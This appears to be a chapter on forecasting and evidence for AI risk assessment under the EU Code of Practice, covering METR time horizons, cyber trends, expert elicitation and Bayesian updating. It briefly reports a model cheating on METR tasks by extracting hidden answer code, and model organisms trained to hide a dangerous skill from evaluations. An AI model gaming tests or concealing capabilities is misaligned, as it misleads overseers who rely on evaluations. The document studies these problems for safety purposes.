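Competition law limits what companies may share, even if they are all willing to share it. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated conduct that restrict competition, and competitors can infringe it by exchanging commercially sensitive information. Sharing a method for testing hacking skills, or a warning about a newly found weakness, should rarely cause problems. Sharing release dates, prices or the planned capabilities of unreleased models is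 much riskier, because competitors could use this information to coordinate their plans.

The Code's forecasting provision comes close to this line. A company's Framework must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, and Measure 1.1 allows it to draw on aggregate forecasts and surveys produced with other providers. Each company's estimate reveals something about its plans. An independent body could collect the individual answers and return only a combined range, but this gives limited protection when there are few participants. If three companies take part and each receives the average, any two can calculate the third's answer by sharing their own.

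## Forecasts of capability trends

Tests of a company's own models and its rivals' models measure current capabilities. Safeguards can take months to build, so the company also needs to estimate what later models will be able to do. Most of these forecasts extend a past growth rate, and the results depend heavily on which past period the forecaster uses.

### From a trend to a date

Measure 3.1 gives as examples trends in four inputs to AI development: computing power, algorithmic efficiency, data and energy. Gains in the first two multiply. If each year developers use four times as much computing power, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third, the effect is the same as using twelve times as much computing power with unchanged algorithms. Forecasts of data and energy mostly help to judge how long such growth can last, because larger training runs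 need more of both.

Efficiency also determines who can afford a capability that already exists. Suppose it costs €100,000 to have a model carry out an entire attack on a hospital, and the cost halves every six months. After about 3.3 years, the same attack would cost €1,000. The number of attempted attacks could then rise sharply even if no developer had released a more capable model.

To estimate what future models will be able to do, forecasters usually extrapolate performance on tasks. The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for the task. The model itself usually works much faster. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d days, then after t days it is

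H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Suppose a company believes that the hospital attack would take an expert 160 hours of work, or four working weeks. A horizon of 160 hours is log₂(160/12) ≈ 3.74 doublings away. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023 and 196 days for models since 2019. Counting from Opus 4.6's release, models would reach 160 hours in about January 2027, June 2027 or February 2028, so the choice of data window alone moves the date by more than a year.

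The starting value is also uncertain. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The table gives the number of days until the horizon reaches 160 hours for each combination.

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 438 | 644 | 964 |
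| 12 hours | 333 | 490 | 732 |
| 66 hours | 114 | 167 | 250 |

The nine results are not equally plausible, because a low starting value fits poorly with the fastest doubling time, 89 days. If METR's tasks overstate the newest models' capabilities, growth since 2024 has also been slower than that doubling time suggests.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's current set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid professionals to complete the task as fast as they could and took the geometric mean of the successful times. It estimated the rest. Each model attempts each task several times, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the results. The formula that METR (2026) set out in March is equivalent to

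p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the model's 50% horizon, and β a number that determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was 12 hours but the 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes, which makes β about 0.6. If the curve holds for longer tasks, the model would already complete a 160-hour task in 17% of attempts. This figure is rough, because no task in the set is longer than 30 hours, and with β = 1 it would be 7%. At 17%, a criminal group making ten independent attempts would have about an 85% chance of at least one success, so the danger in the hospital scenario would begin well before the 50% horizon reaches 160 hours. A company should therefore decide what success rate an attacker needs before calculating when models will reach it.

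METR revised its method twice in early 2026. In January it expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. People have completed only 5 of those 31 under timed conditions. The change lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mainly because the tasks had changed, not the models.

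In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made all the fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The mistake had tended to overstate the horizons of strong models and understate those of weak ones, so the doubling times from January are probably a little too short.

METR also tested how much other reasonable choices would change the result for Opus 4.6. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut its horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success cut the horizon to 9 hours, even though it raised the model's success rate, because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Errors of this size have a limited effect on a forecast. At a doubling time of 131 days, starting from a horizon of 7 hours instead of 12 delays each forecast date by about three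 months.

A bigger problem is that the tasks have become too easy for the newest models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable (update log, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In June, METR (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In September, METR (2026) ran five tasks on Claude Opus 5.5 to help assess the narrower question of whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI R&D capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

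A company that extrapolates from 12 hours to 160 is therefore using the chart well beyond the range where METR trusts it. The company could build its own longer tests, but these would show how fast older models improved only if it ran the older models on them too.

### The cyber trend and the Epoch index

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks a trend that is more relevant to the hospital scenario. It gives models self-contained cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a system, and calculates the length of task that they complete 80% of the time. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI considers it unclear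 whether the two models are an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

The first revision alone made a large difference to a company's planning. A capability three doublings away would take 24 months at the November rate and 14 at the February rate. The February estimate of the doubling time did not depend heavily on any single model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one was left out.

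AISI is also running out of tasks hard enough to measure the most capable models. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, partly because success rates without this cap are too high to calculate a time horizon. The published figures therefore understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could achieve. AISI also has two longer exercises in which a model attacks a simulated company network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. However, the networks had no active defences, and the model started with access to them.

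The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score so that it doesn't depend on a single set of tasks. Anthropic uses its own version, which METR examined during an 11-week investigation of the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

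According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so other companies cannot check the estimate properly.

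The estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support a different account, in which growth was steady except for a single jump at Mythos. He thinks this account no longer holds once the internal models are included. If he is right, a company that relies on public data may not notice an acceleration until months after it began.

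### Which extrapolations held

METR's first published trend, from March 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. Refitting the whole series in January 2026 gave a similar doubling time of 196 days. However, progress in the year after the first publication was faster than the trend predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, has a horizon of about one hour on the current tasks. Doubling every 196 days would have led to 3.6 hours a year later, but Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval is above 5.

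In January 2026, METR (2026) still stood by the long-run trend and its extrapolation to a horizon of 167 working hours, or one month, in 2030. But Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, and even at the slow doubling time of 196 days, the horizon would reach 167 hours in early 2028. The long-run growth rate has held up better than the 2030 date.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, published a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she chose a higher figure in case growth had sped up. By 5 March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she considered the forecast much too conservative. Because the chart is unreliable above 16 hours, it may never be possible to measure her error from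 it.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, accepts that Opus 4.6 is better than earlier models but doubts that anyone can say by how much. He thinks the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. The later results from AISI and Anthropic make a pure artefact less likely because they use different tests. But all three measures favour tasks that a computer can score, so they could share a bias.

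Data from inside AI companies, by contrast, suggests slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The paper has little comparable data from Anthropic. Its finding is compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic, because a model can improve quickly on well-defined tasks and slowly on the vague, interconnected ones that make up much of a researcher's week.

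### From benchmark trends to harm

Time horizons differ widely between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software, with doubling times of two to six months. In tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software. A company therefore cannot apply a date forecast from the software trend to harmful manipulation or to laboratory work with viruses.

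METR's tasks also differ from real work in ways that matter to an attacker. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are so contrived that the benchmark is almost no evidence of AI's wider effects. He draws partly on METR's own list of differences, one of which is that mistakes are penalized in few of the tasks. On a hospital network, one clumsy step can alert the security staff and end the attack, so a model that passes a test on its third try might fail in a real attack.

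This criticism is weaker for some parts of cyber offence than for most office work. An attacker can check automatically whether attack code runs, as in a benchmark. A criminal can also choose to attack hospitals where mistakes go unnoticed. The trend is probably a better guide to how fast models will learn to write working attack code than to how often a whole extortion attempt will succeed.

Even a perfect capability forecast would not show how many attacks will occur or how much damage each will do. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, so harm may grow more slowly than capability, or fall. Information on how people use a model can help to check how harm is changing. At the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, in July, the AI Office discussed how such information could support systemic risk assessments, as CADE reported.

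### Timeline estimates in the Framework

Measure 1.1 requires a company to estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The company must do this for every systemic risk for which it has defined tiers. Each estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

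In the hospital example, the next tier might begin when a model completes a 160-hour simulated attack half the time. The company would start from its own best model, not the best one on METR's chart. If its model has a horizon of 3 hours and the leading model has one of 12 hours, the company's model is two doublings behind, or about 262 days at a doubling time of 131 days.

The measure refers to when the company will "have" such a model, which can be well before release. A company should therefore include its unreleased models in its forecast, and its own training results are likely to be the best evidence. Recital (d) of the European Commission's chapter treats information about future developments as subject to change, so a company has no good reason to be vague for fear of being held to a date.

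For most companies, the hardest part is connecting the trend to the tier. A tier such as "significant help to a moderately skilled attacker" isn't defined in hours, so a company can't use a doubling time to forecast when a model will reach it. The company could choose a test result that counts as reaching the tier and forecast when a model will achieve that result. If it later finds that the test was too easy or too hard, it has to revise both the tier and the date.

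### Forecasts made with other providers

Pooling forecasts with other providers, as Measure 1.1 allows, improves accuracy because individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose five providers each forecast a date with a typical error of 12 months. If their errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 12/√5, or about 5 months.

Their errors are unlikely to be independent, because all five companies can see the same METR chart. If ρ is the correlation between any two companies' errors and s the typical error of each, the error of the average of n forecasts is

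s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With ρ = 0.7, the average of the five is off by about 10.5 months, hardly better than a single forecast, though the agreement between them would still look reassuring. Herding makes this worse, since a company that has seen the others' answers may move towards them to avoid standing out. An organiser can limit herding by collecting each company's forecast and reasons before anyone sees the others' answers. It can also ask each company to start from its own data.

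Companies may also answer strategically. A company that predicts a late date for a dangerous capability can postpone expensive safeguards and may attract less attention from the AI Office, while a company seeking investors may prefer an early date. Using the median limits the influence of one extreme answer but does not help if most companies bias their answers in the same direction. Publishing the accuracy of each company's past forecasts would give companies a reason to be honest, although it would take a year or more to work.

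Asking each company when any developer's model will pass a test, rather than when its own will, can reduce both strategic answers and the competition-law problem, because the answer reveals much less about the company's plans. Each company could then privately adjust the joint forecast using what it knows about its own position.

The AI Office could be the independent organiser of such a survey. The drafting chairs urged it to set up a foresight unit to follow developments at the frontier, because nobody there had that job at the time. But companies might be less candid with the authority that can fine them, so a research institute may be a better choice. Expert panels, which can include people with no stake in any developer, would provide a useful comparison.

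### Stating uncertainty and updating the forecast

A forecast given as a single date does not show the assumptions behind it. The company in the hospital example could instead assign a probability to each growth rate. It might give 30% to the 89-day doubling time, 40% to 131 days, 20% to 196 days and 10% to slower growth. Its forecast would then be a 30% chance of a 160-hour horizon by January 2027, 70% by June 2027 and 90% by February 2028. A reader at the AI Office who thinks the 20% is too low can see how a different weight would change the result. A fuller forecast would also vary the starting value.

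The 10% is necessary because past data cannot show when growth will slow. METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the data up to March 2025 better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve did. But a curve that eventually levels off looks almost the same as an exponential early on, and small changes in the data would greatly change its estimated ceiling. Growth could also be faster, and METR notes that in one well-known model of AI timelines, changing a single assumption about how growth accelerates can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer between 2028 and 2050. A company that uses such a model should report how much its answer changes with that assumption.

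For planning, the early part of a forecast's date range matters more than the middle. If a safeguard takes six months to build, a company that waits until six months before its median forecast date accepts a 50% chance of being late. The company should start much sooner if being late could lead to attacks on hospitals and being early would only take up some engineers' time.

Measure 1.3 requires a company to keep the information in its Framework up to date. At a doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon grows almost sevenfold in a year, so an annual revision would be too slow. Cotra's forecast needed revising after seven weeks. A sensible minimum is one revision per doubling time, which at current estimates means every three to six months. The company should also revise its forecast when a new model falls outside the predicted range, when the benchmark's tasks or method change, and when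 models reach the top of its scale.

The company should keep its old forecasts and compare them with what happened. Measure 1.3 already requires a changelog that explains how and why the Framework has changed. If each revision in the log moved the forecast date earlier, the company's method probably responds too slowly to acceleration, and its next estimate should be earlier than the date the method produces.

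## Expert panels and consultation of affected people

Trend data can show how fast models are improving, but not how many criminals will use them or how a lonely teenager will react to a chatbot. For such questions, Measure 3.1 suggests interviewing experts or convening expert panels, and conducting interviews, surveys and other research with lay people. Experts have a mixed record on AI, so the value of consulting them depends heavily on how a company chooses them, questions them and combines their answers.

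### Interviews and structured elicitation

Suppose an employee asks a hospital security specialist whether AI will make ransomware worse, and the specialist says it's "quite likely". The employee may take this to mean 60% when the specialist meant 90%, and neither has specified a time period or a baseline. If the employee then mentions this view when asking a second specialist, the second answer is no longer independent.

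Structured elicitation reduces these problems by following a fixed procedure. Every expert answers the same precise question, such as "If groups of five criminals with this model made 100 attempts to extort mid-sized European hospitals in 2027, how many would succeed?" Each expert first answers alone, giving a numerical estimate, a range and written reasons. The company decides in advance how it will combine the answers. Informal interviews are still useful beforehand because specialists can explain how attacks unfold and which questions are worth asking.

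Even professionals can get the wording wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute asked members what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" may think rapid progress is very unlikely. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the error in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

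### A Delphi process step by step

In a Delphi process, experts give estimates over several rounds and see anonymous feedback from the others between rounds. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a variant in which the experts hold a discussion between two rounds of estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) used this protocol to estimate how AI would change the risk of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Nine of the paper's 20 authors, including Murray, did the work at SaferAI, a French non-profit.

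Nine cybersecurity experts first worked alone. They had baseline figures for attacks without AI, and had to imagine attackers using a model that could solve a particular benchmark task. For each factor in the risk model, they gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the lowest and highest.

Experts choose their own confidence levels, so analysts have to convert the ranges to a common level to compare them. A simple method is to stretch each side of the range in proportion. Suppose an expert's best guess is 5% and she is 60% confident that the truth lies between 2% and 10%. Multiplying the distance from her best guess to each end by 90/60 gives a 90% range from 0.5% to 12.5%. Murray and colleagues instead fitted a probability distribution to each expert's answers.

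The experts then met online to compare their estimates and reasons. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, led the discussion. Such a meeting can expose misunderstandings. For example, an expert with a very high estimate may have assumed that the criminals already had a stolen password. Afterwards, each expert gave a final estimate alone.

The team combined the answers by running a simulation that repeatedly picked one expert at random, with equal weight for each, and used that expert's figures for every factor. This kept each expert's assumptions together, which is sensible because someone who expects many new attackers may also expect them to be less skilled.

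The process is time-consuming. The ransomware model required 50 estimates from each expert in each round, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates that a single risk model takes up to a month of part-time work. A company with several scenarios for each of four specified risks could not repeat the whole process before every release, but it could keep a standing panel and ask it only about what had changed.

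### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes such performance weighting as one of the standard methods in high-stakes fields.

The experts begin with "seed questions", whose answers the analyst knows but they do not. One might be how many days the median hospital in an unpublished survey needed to restore its systems. For each question, an expert gives three values that they believe the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

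These values create four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, they should contain about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The analyst compares the actual shares s with these expected shares p:

I = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄).

An empty interval adds zero. For a well-calibrated expert who answers N questions, 2N × I approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would deviate at least this much by chance.

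Suppose the true answers to ten questions fall into Anna's four intervals 1, 4, 5 and 0 times, and into Ben's 2, 2, 3 and 3 times. Anna's calibration score is about 0.68 and Ben's is about 0.014. Ben is overconfident, because half of the answers fell outside his ranges, which should have contained 90% of them.

Anna could have achieved good calibration with ranges too wide to be useful. The model therefore also calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and multiplies it by the calibration score. If Ben's information score were twice Anna's, she would still get 96% of the combined weight. Analysts can set a minimum calibration score, below which an expert's weight is zero.

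The method depends on how closely the seed questions resemble the real ones. Someone who knows how long hospitals take to recover may be poor at predicting what criminals would do with a model that does not exist yet. Ten questions is also a small sample, and a different ten might give the experts different weights.

### Combining estimates of 1%, 5% and 40%

Suppose three experts estimate the chance that an attack on a hospital succeeds with the model's help, and their estimates are 1%, 5% and 40%. The arithmetic mean is 15.3% and the median is 5%.

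To take the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 1/99, 5/95 and 40/60. The cube root of their product is about 0.071, which converts back to a probability of 0.071/1.071, or 6.6%. The table shows how each method responds when one expert's estimate becomes more extreme.

| Three estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
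|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 40% | 15.3% | 5% | 6.6% |
| 1%, 5%, 80% | 28.7% | 5% | 11.4% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 40% | 15.0% | 5% | 1.5% |

High estimates raise the arithmetic mean, and a single very low estimate can bring the geometric mean of odds close to zero. The median does not depend on how extreme these estimates are.

If the company thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, it should use the arithmetic mean to calculate expected harm. With 100 attempts a year, it would expect about 15 successful attacks. The median would imply five, and would give the expert who said 40% no more influence than if she had said 6%. But the company should first find out why she said 40%. If she knows of a weakness the others have overlooked, even 15.3% may be too low.

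Performance weights could matter more than the choice of average. If seed questions gave the three experts weights of 60%, 35% and 5%, the weighted mean would be 4.4%, and reversing the weights would raise it to 25.8%. Whatever method it uses, the company should report the individual estimates, because an average doesn't show that they differ by a factor of 40.

### How experts have performed on AI questions

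Experts have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and concludes that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. One reader replied that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

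A later survey, from April and May 2026, gave a similar result. The median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey had closed. The same experts did not expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030, but even at the slowest of METR's doubling times, models would reach it about nine months after Mythos Preview.

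Experts made the opposite mistake when they predicted how much models help people in practice. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

| Novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
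|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With only nine successes in the trial, chance alone could explain the gap between 12% and 6.6%, but it is very unlikely to explain the gap between 27% and 5.2%. The virologists did worst, perhaps because people with years of practice forget how hard a technique is for beginners. However, the groups were too small to establish a clear difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall in an earlier tournament with 169 participants and 38 questions.

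A company therefore cannot correct expert estimates by raising them all. A panel may predict that a benchmark result will come later than it does, and also overestimate what that result means for an attacker. The company should ask separately about when the result will come and what it would mean for an attacker.

An earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, deliberately or by accident. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but the study reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

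If the experts' forecasts are taken literally, their median estimate should then have been 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues later asked 77 forecasters about a similar event, the median was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the two groups differed and the second question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Even so, a company should question its panel again when such a condition comes true, because experts may not update as they said they would.

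Parry and colleagues' forecasters also disagreed widely, which the median does not show. The middle half of their forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. After they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, the range narrowed considerably and the median fell to 0.2%. This suggests that they had disagreed partly because they had different information, although people can also converge on a wrong answer.

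SaferAI's panel disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers (N in the formula for expected harm) and the damage per attack (D). Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts recognised their uncertainty much better than others. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions at this stage. The written reasons may be more useful to a company because they show which assumption to test next.

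### Who is an expert in something that has not happened

Nobody has experience of a mass-casualty attack with AI, so a panel needs people who know different parts of the problem. For biological risks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends biosecurity experts who can estimate from benchmark results how much practical help a model would give an attacker, weapons specialists who can judge the scenarios, and people who work in biodefence. Training in calibration is more important for a biological panel than for a cybersecurity panel, because cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incident data, while a biological panel has to rely more on reasoning about attacks that have never occurred.

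Few people know both AI and a particular danger well, and many are busy. SaferAI invited 43 experts to take part in a study, and nine agreed. People who find the risk alarming may be more willing to spend weeks on such a study, which could bias the result. A company can check for this by asking everyone it invites for one quick estimate, then comparing the estimates of those who join with those of people who decline.

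The shortage makes simulated experts attractive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants wanted to explore using language models as substitutes, although some worried about the lack of evidence that they work. Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented expert profiles and compared its answers with those of their human panel. Its probabilities were within 6% of the panel's on average, but its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. Nobody knows which was closer to the truth, but a company that replaced its panel with its own model could have a conflict of interest and get a lower estimate of risk.

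### Paid advisers and confidentiality

The Code does not require panel members under Measure 3.1 to be "independent external", its term for people who do not depend on the company. They also do not need the qualifications in Appendix 3.4, such as a PhD or three years of relevant work, which apply only to evaluation teams. EU environmental law, by contrast, has rules on the competence of experts.

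A company that wants a credible panel can voluntarily adopt the independence standard and the conflict-of-interest policies required by the Code's definition. The definition rules out financial dependence, but not all payment. A professor who receives €2,000 for a week's work hardly depends on the company, but a consultant who earns half her income from it does. The fee should be the same whatever the expert concludes, and someone other than the product team should choose the members.

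An employer's influence on experts may be smaller than critics fear, at least on general questions. LEAP's 76 industry experts include 20 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia. When the institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, 7.8% of the comparisons showed a significant difference, and chance would produce about 5%. But an expert faces less pressure when forecasting AI progress for a research institute than when telling a client that its next product is too dangerous to sell.

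Confidentiality terms can be a bigger problem than fees. Experts may have to see unreleased test results, so a company can reasonably ask them to keep those results secret. If the contract also covers the experts' own estimates, the company could report a median of 5% without disclosing an estimate of 40%. Measure 7.4 lets external evaluators control the publication of their findings. A company could give its panel a similar right, with an exception for details that would help an attacker.

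In the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code, Measure 1.1 requires a company to describe in its Framework whether and by what process input from external actors affects its decision to proceed with a model. A company that consults a panel but gives it no role in that decision should therefore say so.

### What affected people can contribute

Specialists can explain how a chatbot might manipulate someone, but users know when they turn to it, what they tell it and whom they no longer ask for advice. Interviews with teenagers might reveal that they use a chatbot mostly at night, hide it from their parents and follow its advice about friends. A test based on single questions would miss all of this. People with disabilities might say that they depend on a model for everyday tasks and that withdrawing it suddenly, which a safety team would regard as a precaution, would harm them.

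Such details are useful for writing scenarios. At its third meeting, the Signatory Taskforce discussed how to define realistic cases of harmful manipulation, including those involving chatbots and widely distributed AI-generated content, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

Lay people can also have different worries from experts. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, 58.3% of experts expected AI to make people in the United States better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Only 36.9% of the public agreed, and 39% expected people to get worse. Similar shares of experts (68.4%) and the public (66.7%) expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships. A company assessing dependence on chatbots could use the disagreement over decisions as a starting point for interviews. The survey cannot establish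 which group is right, and respondents were predicting changes in society rather than reporting their own experiences.

Self-reports are particularly limited as evidence of manipulation, because people cannot report manipulation they don't notice. The Code's description of this risk includes influence that people cannot reasonably detect. A company could supplement interviews with diaries, conversations with relatives, or experiments that measure people's opinions before and after they use a model.

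### How to draw a sample

To estimate how common a problem is, researchers ideally choose people at random from the whole population. This is slow and expensive, so many surveys use volunteers and adjust the results. The members of LEAP's public sample are mostly especially engaged participants from earlier studies, and their answers are weighted to match the US population. If young adults make up 10% of a sample but 15% of the population, each young adult's answers count one and a half times. Weighting cannot correct for differences that the researchers did not measure, such as a greater interest in technology. An American sample is also a weak basis for conclusions about the EU.

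Random samples contain few members of small groups. If 1% of adults relied on a chatbot during a mental health crisis, a random survey of 1,000 adults would find about ten of them. That is enough to estimate roughly how common such use is (about 0.5% to 1.8%), but not how many of these users came to harm. The company could recruit another 200 such people through clinics and charities to study what happened to them. This second sample could not show how common such use is, and it would leave out people who never sought help, so the company needs both samples.

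For interviews, a varied sample matters more than a large one. Researchers choose people who differ in age, language and experience, and often stop when they learn nothing new from further interviews. They also need to obtain informed consent from vulnerable participants, pay them for their time and give them access to support if the conversation distresses them.

### When consultation is only symbolic

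Critics often object that public consultation is symbolic. A company can fix its release date, invite friendly organisations to comment, and then report that it "engaged stakeholders". Measure 3.1 would not prevent this, because it makes participatory methods optional and gives participants no right to a reply. Affected people may then be worse off than with no consultation, because the company can cite their participation as support for a decision they opposed.

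Defenders can answer that Measure 3.1 is about gathering evidence rather than sharing power, so an interview that reveals an overlooked harm is useful even if the participants have no vote on the release. That is a fair description, but the evidence also has to inform the company's evaluations, and consultation can be judged by whether it does. If teenagers report that a chatbot's influence grows over weeks, the company should test conversations that last for weeks or explain why it does not. It therefore needs to talk to the teenagers before it designs the tests.

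The company should also let participants check its summary of what they said, and tell them what it changed in response. If several rounds of consultation have never changed a scenario, a test or an estimate, the company is probably asking the wrong questions or ignoring the answers.

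## Weighing external evidence against the model's own test results

A company's external evidence and its own test results may conflict. For example, its experts might expect a new model to help criminals attack hospitals, while the model fails every hacking test. The Code requires the company to consider both but does not specify how much weight to give each. Bayesian updating, weight-of-evidence assessments and safety cases are established ways to combine such evidence.

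### Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating starts with a prior, which is a probability based on the evidence so far, and revises it when a new result arrives. Suppose the literature and a panel's pooled estimates suggest a 30% chance that a model provides material uplift, meaning it makes criminals substantially more likely to succeed. The company then runs an evaluation that finds no uplift.

How far this should reassure the company depends on the evaluation's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the chance that it detects uplift when there is some, and specificity is the chance that it finds none when there is none. If both are 90%, the probability of uplift after the clean result is

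(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 4.5%.

The numerator is the chance that the model provides uplift and the evaluation misses it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the model provides no uplift and the evaluation finds none.

Under-elicitation lowers the sensitivity. At 50%, the same clean result leaves a probability of

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 19%.

A company that accepted the risk only below 5% would need a sensitivity of at least 89%, so even slight under-elicitation could change its decision.

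Companies rarely know the sensitivity of their evaluations. They could estimate it with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known trait. If a company trained 20 models to have a dangerous skill but hide it, and the evaluation detected the skill in 14, the estimated sensitivity would be 70%. This estimate may be too high, because a skill that developers planted could be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training.

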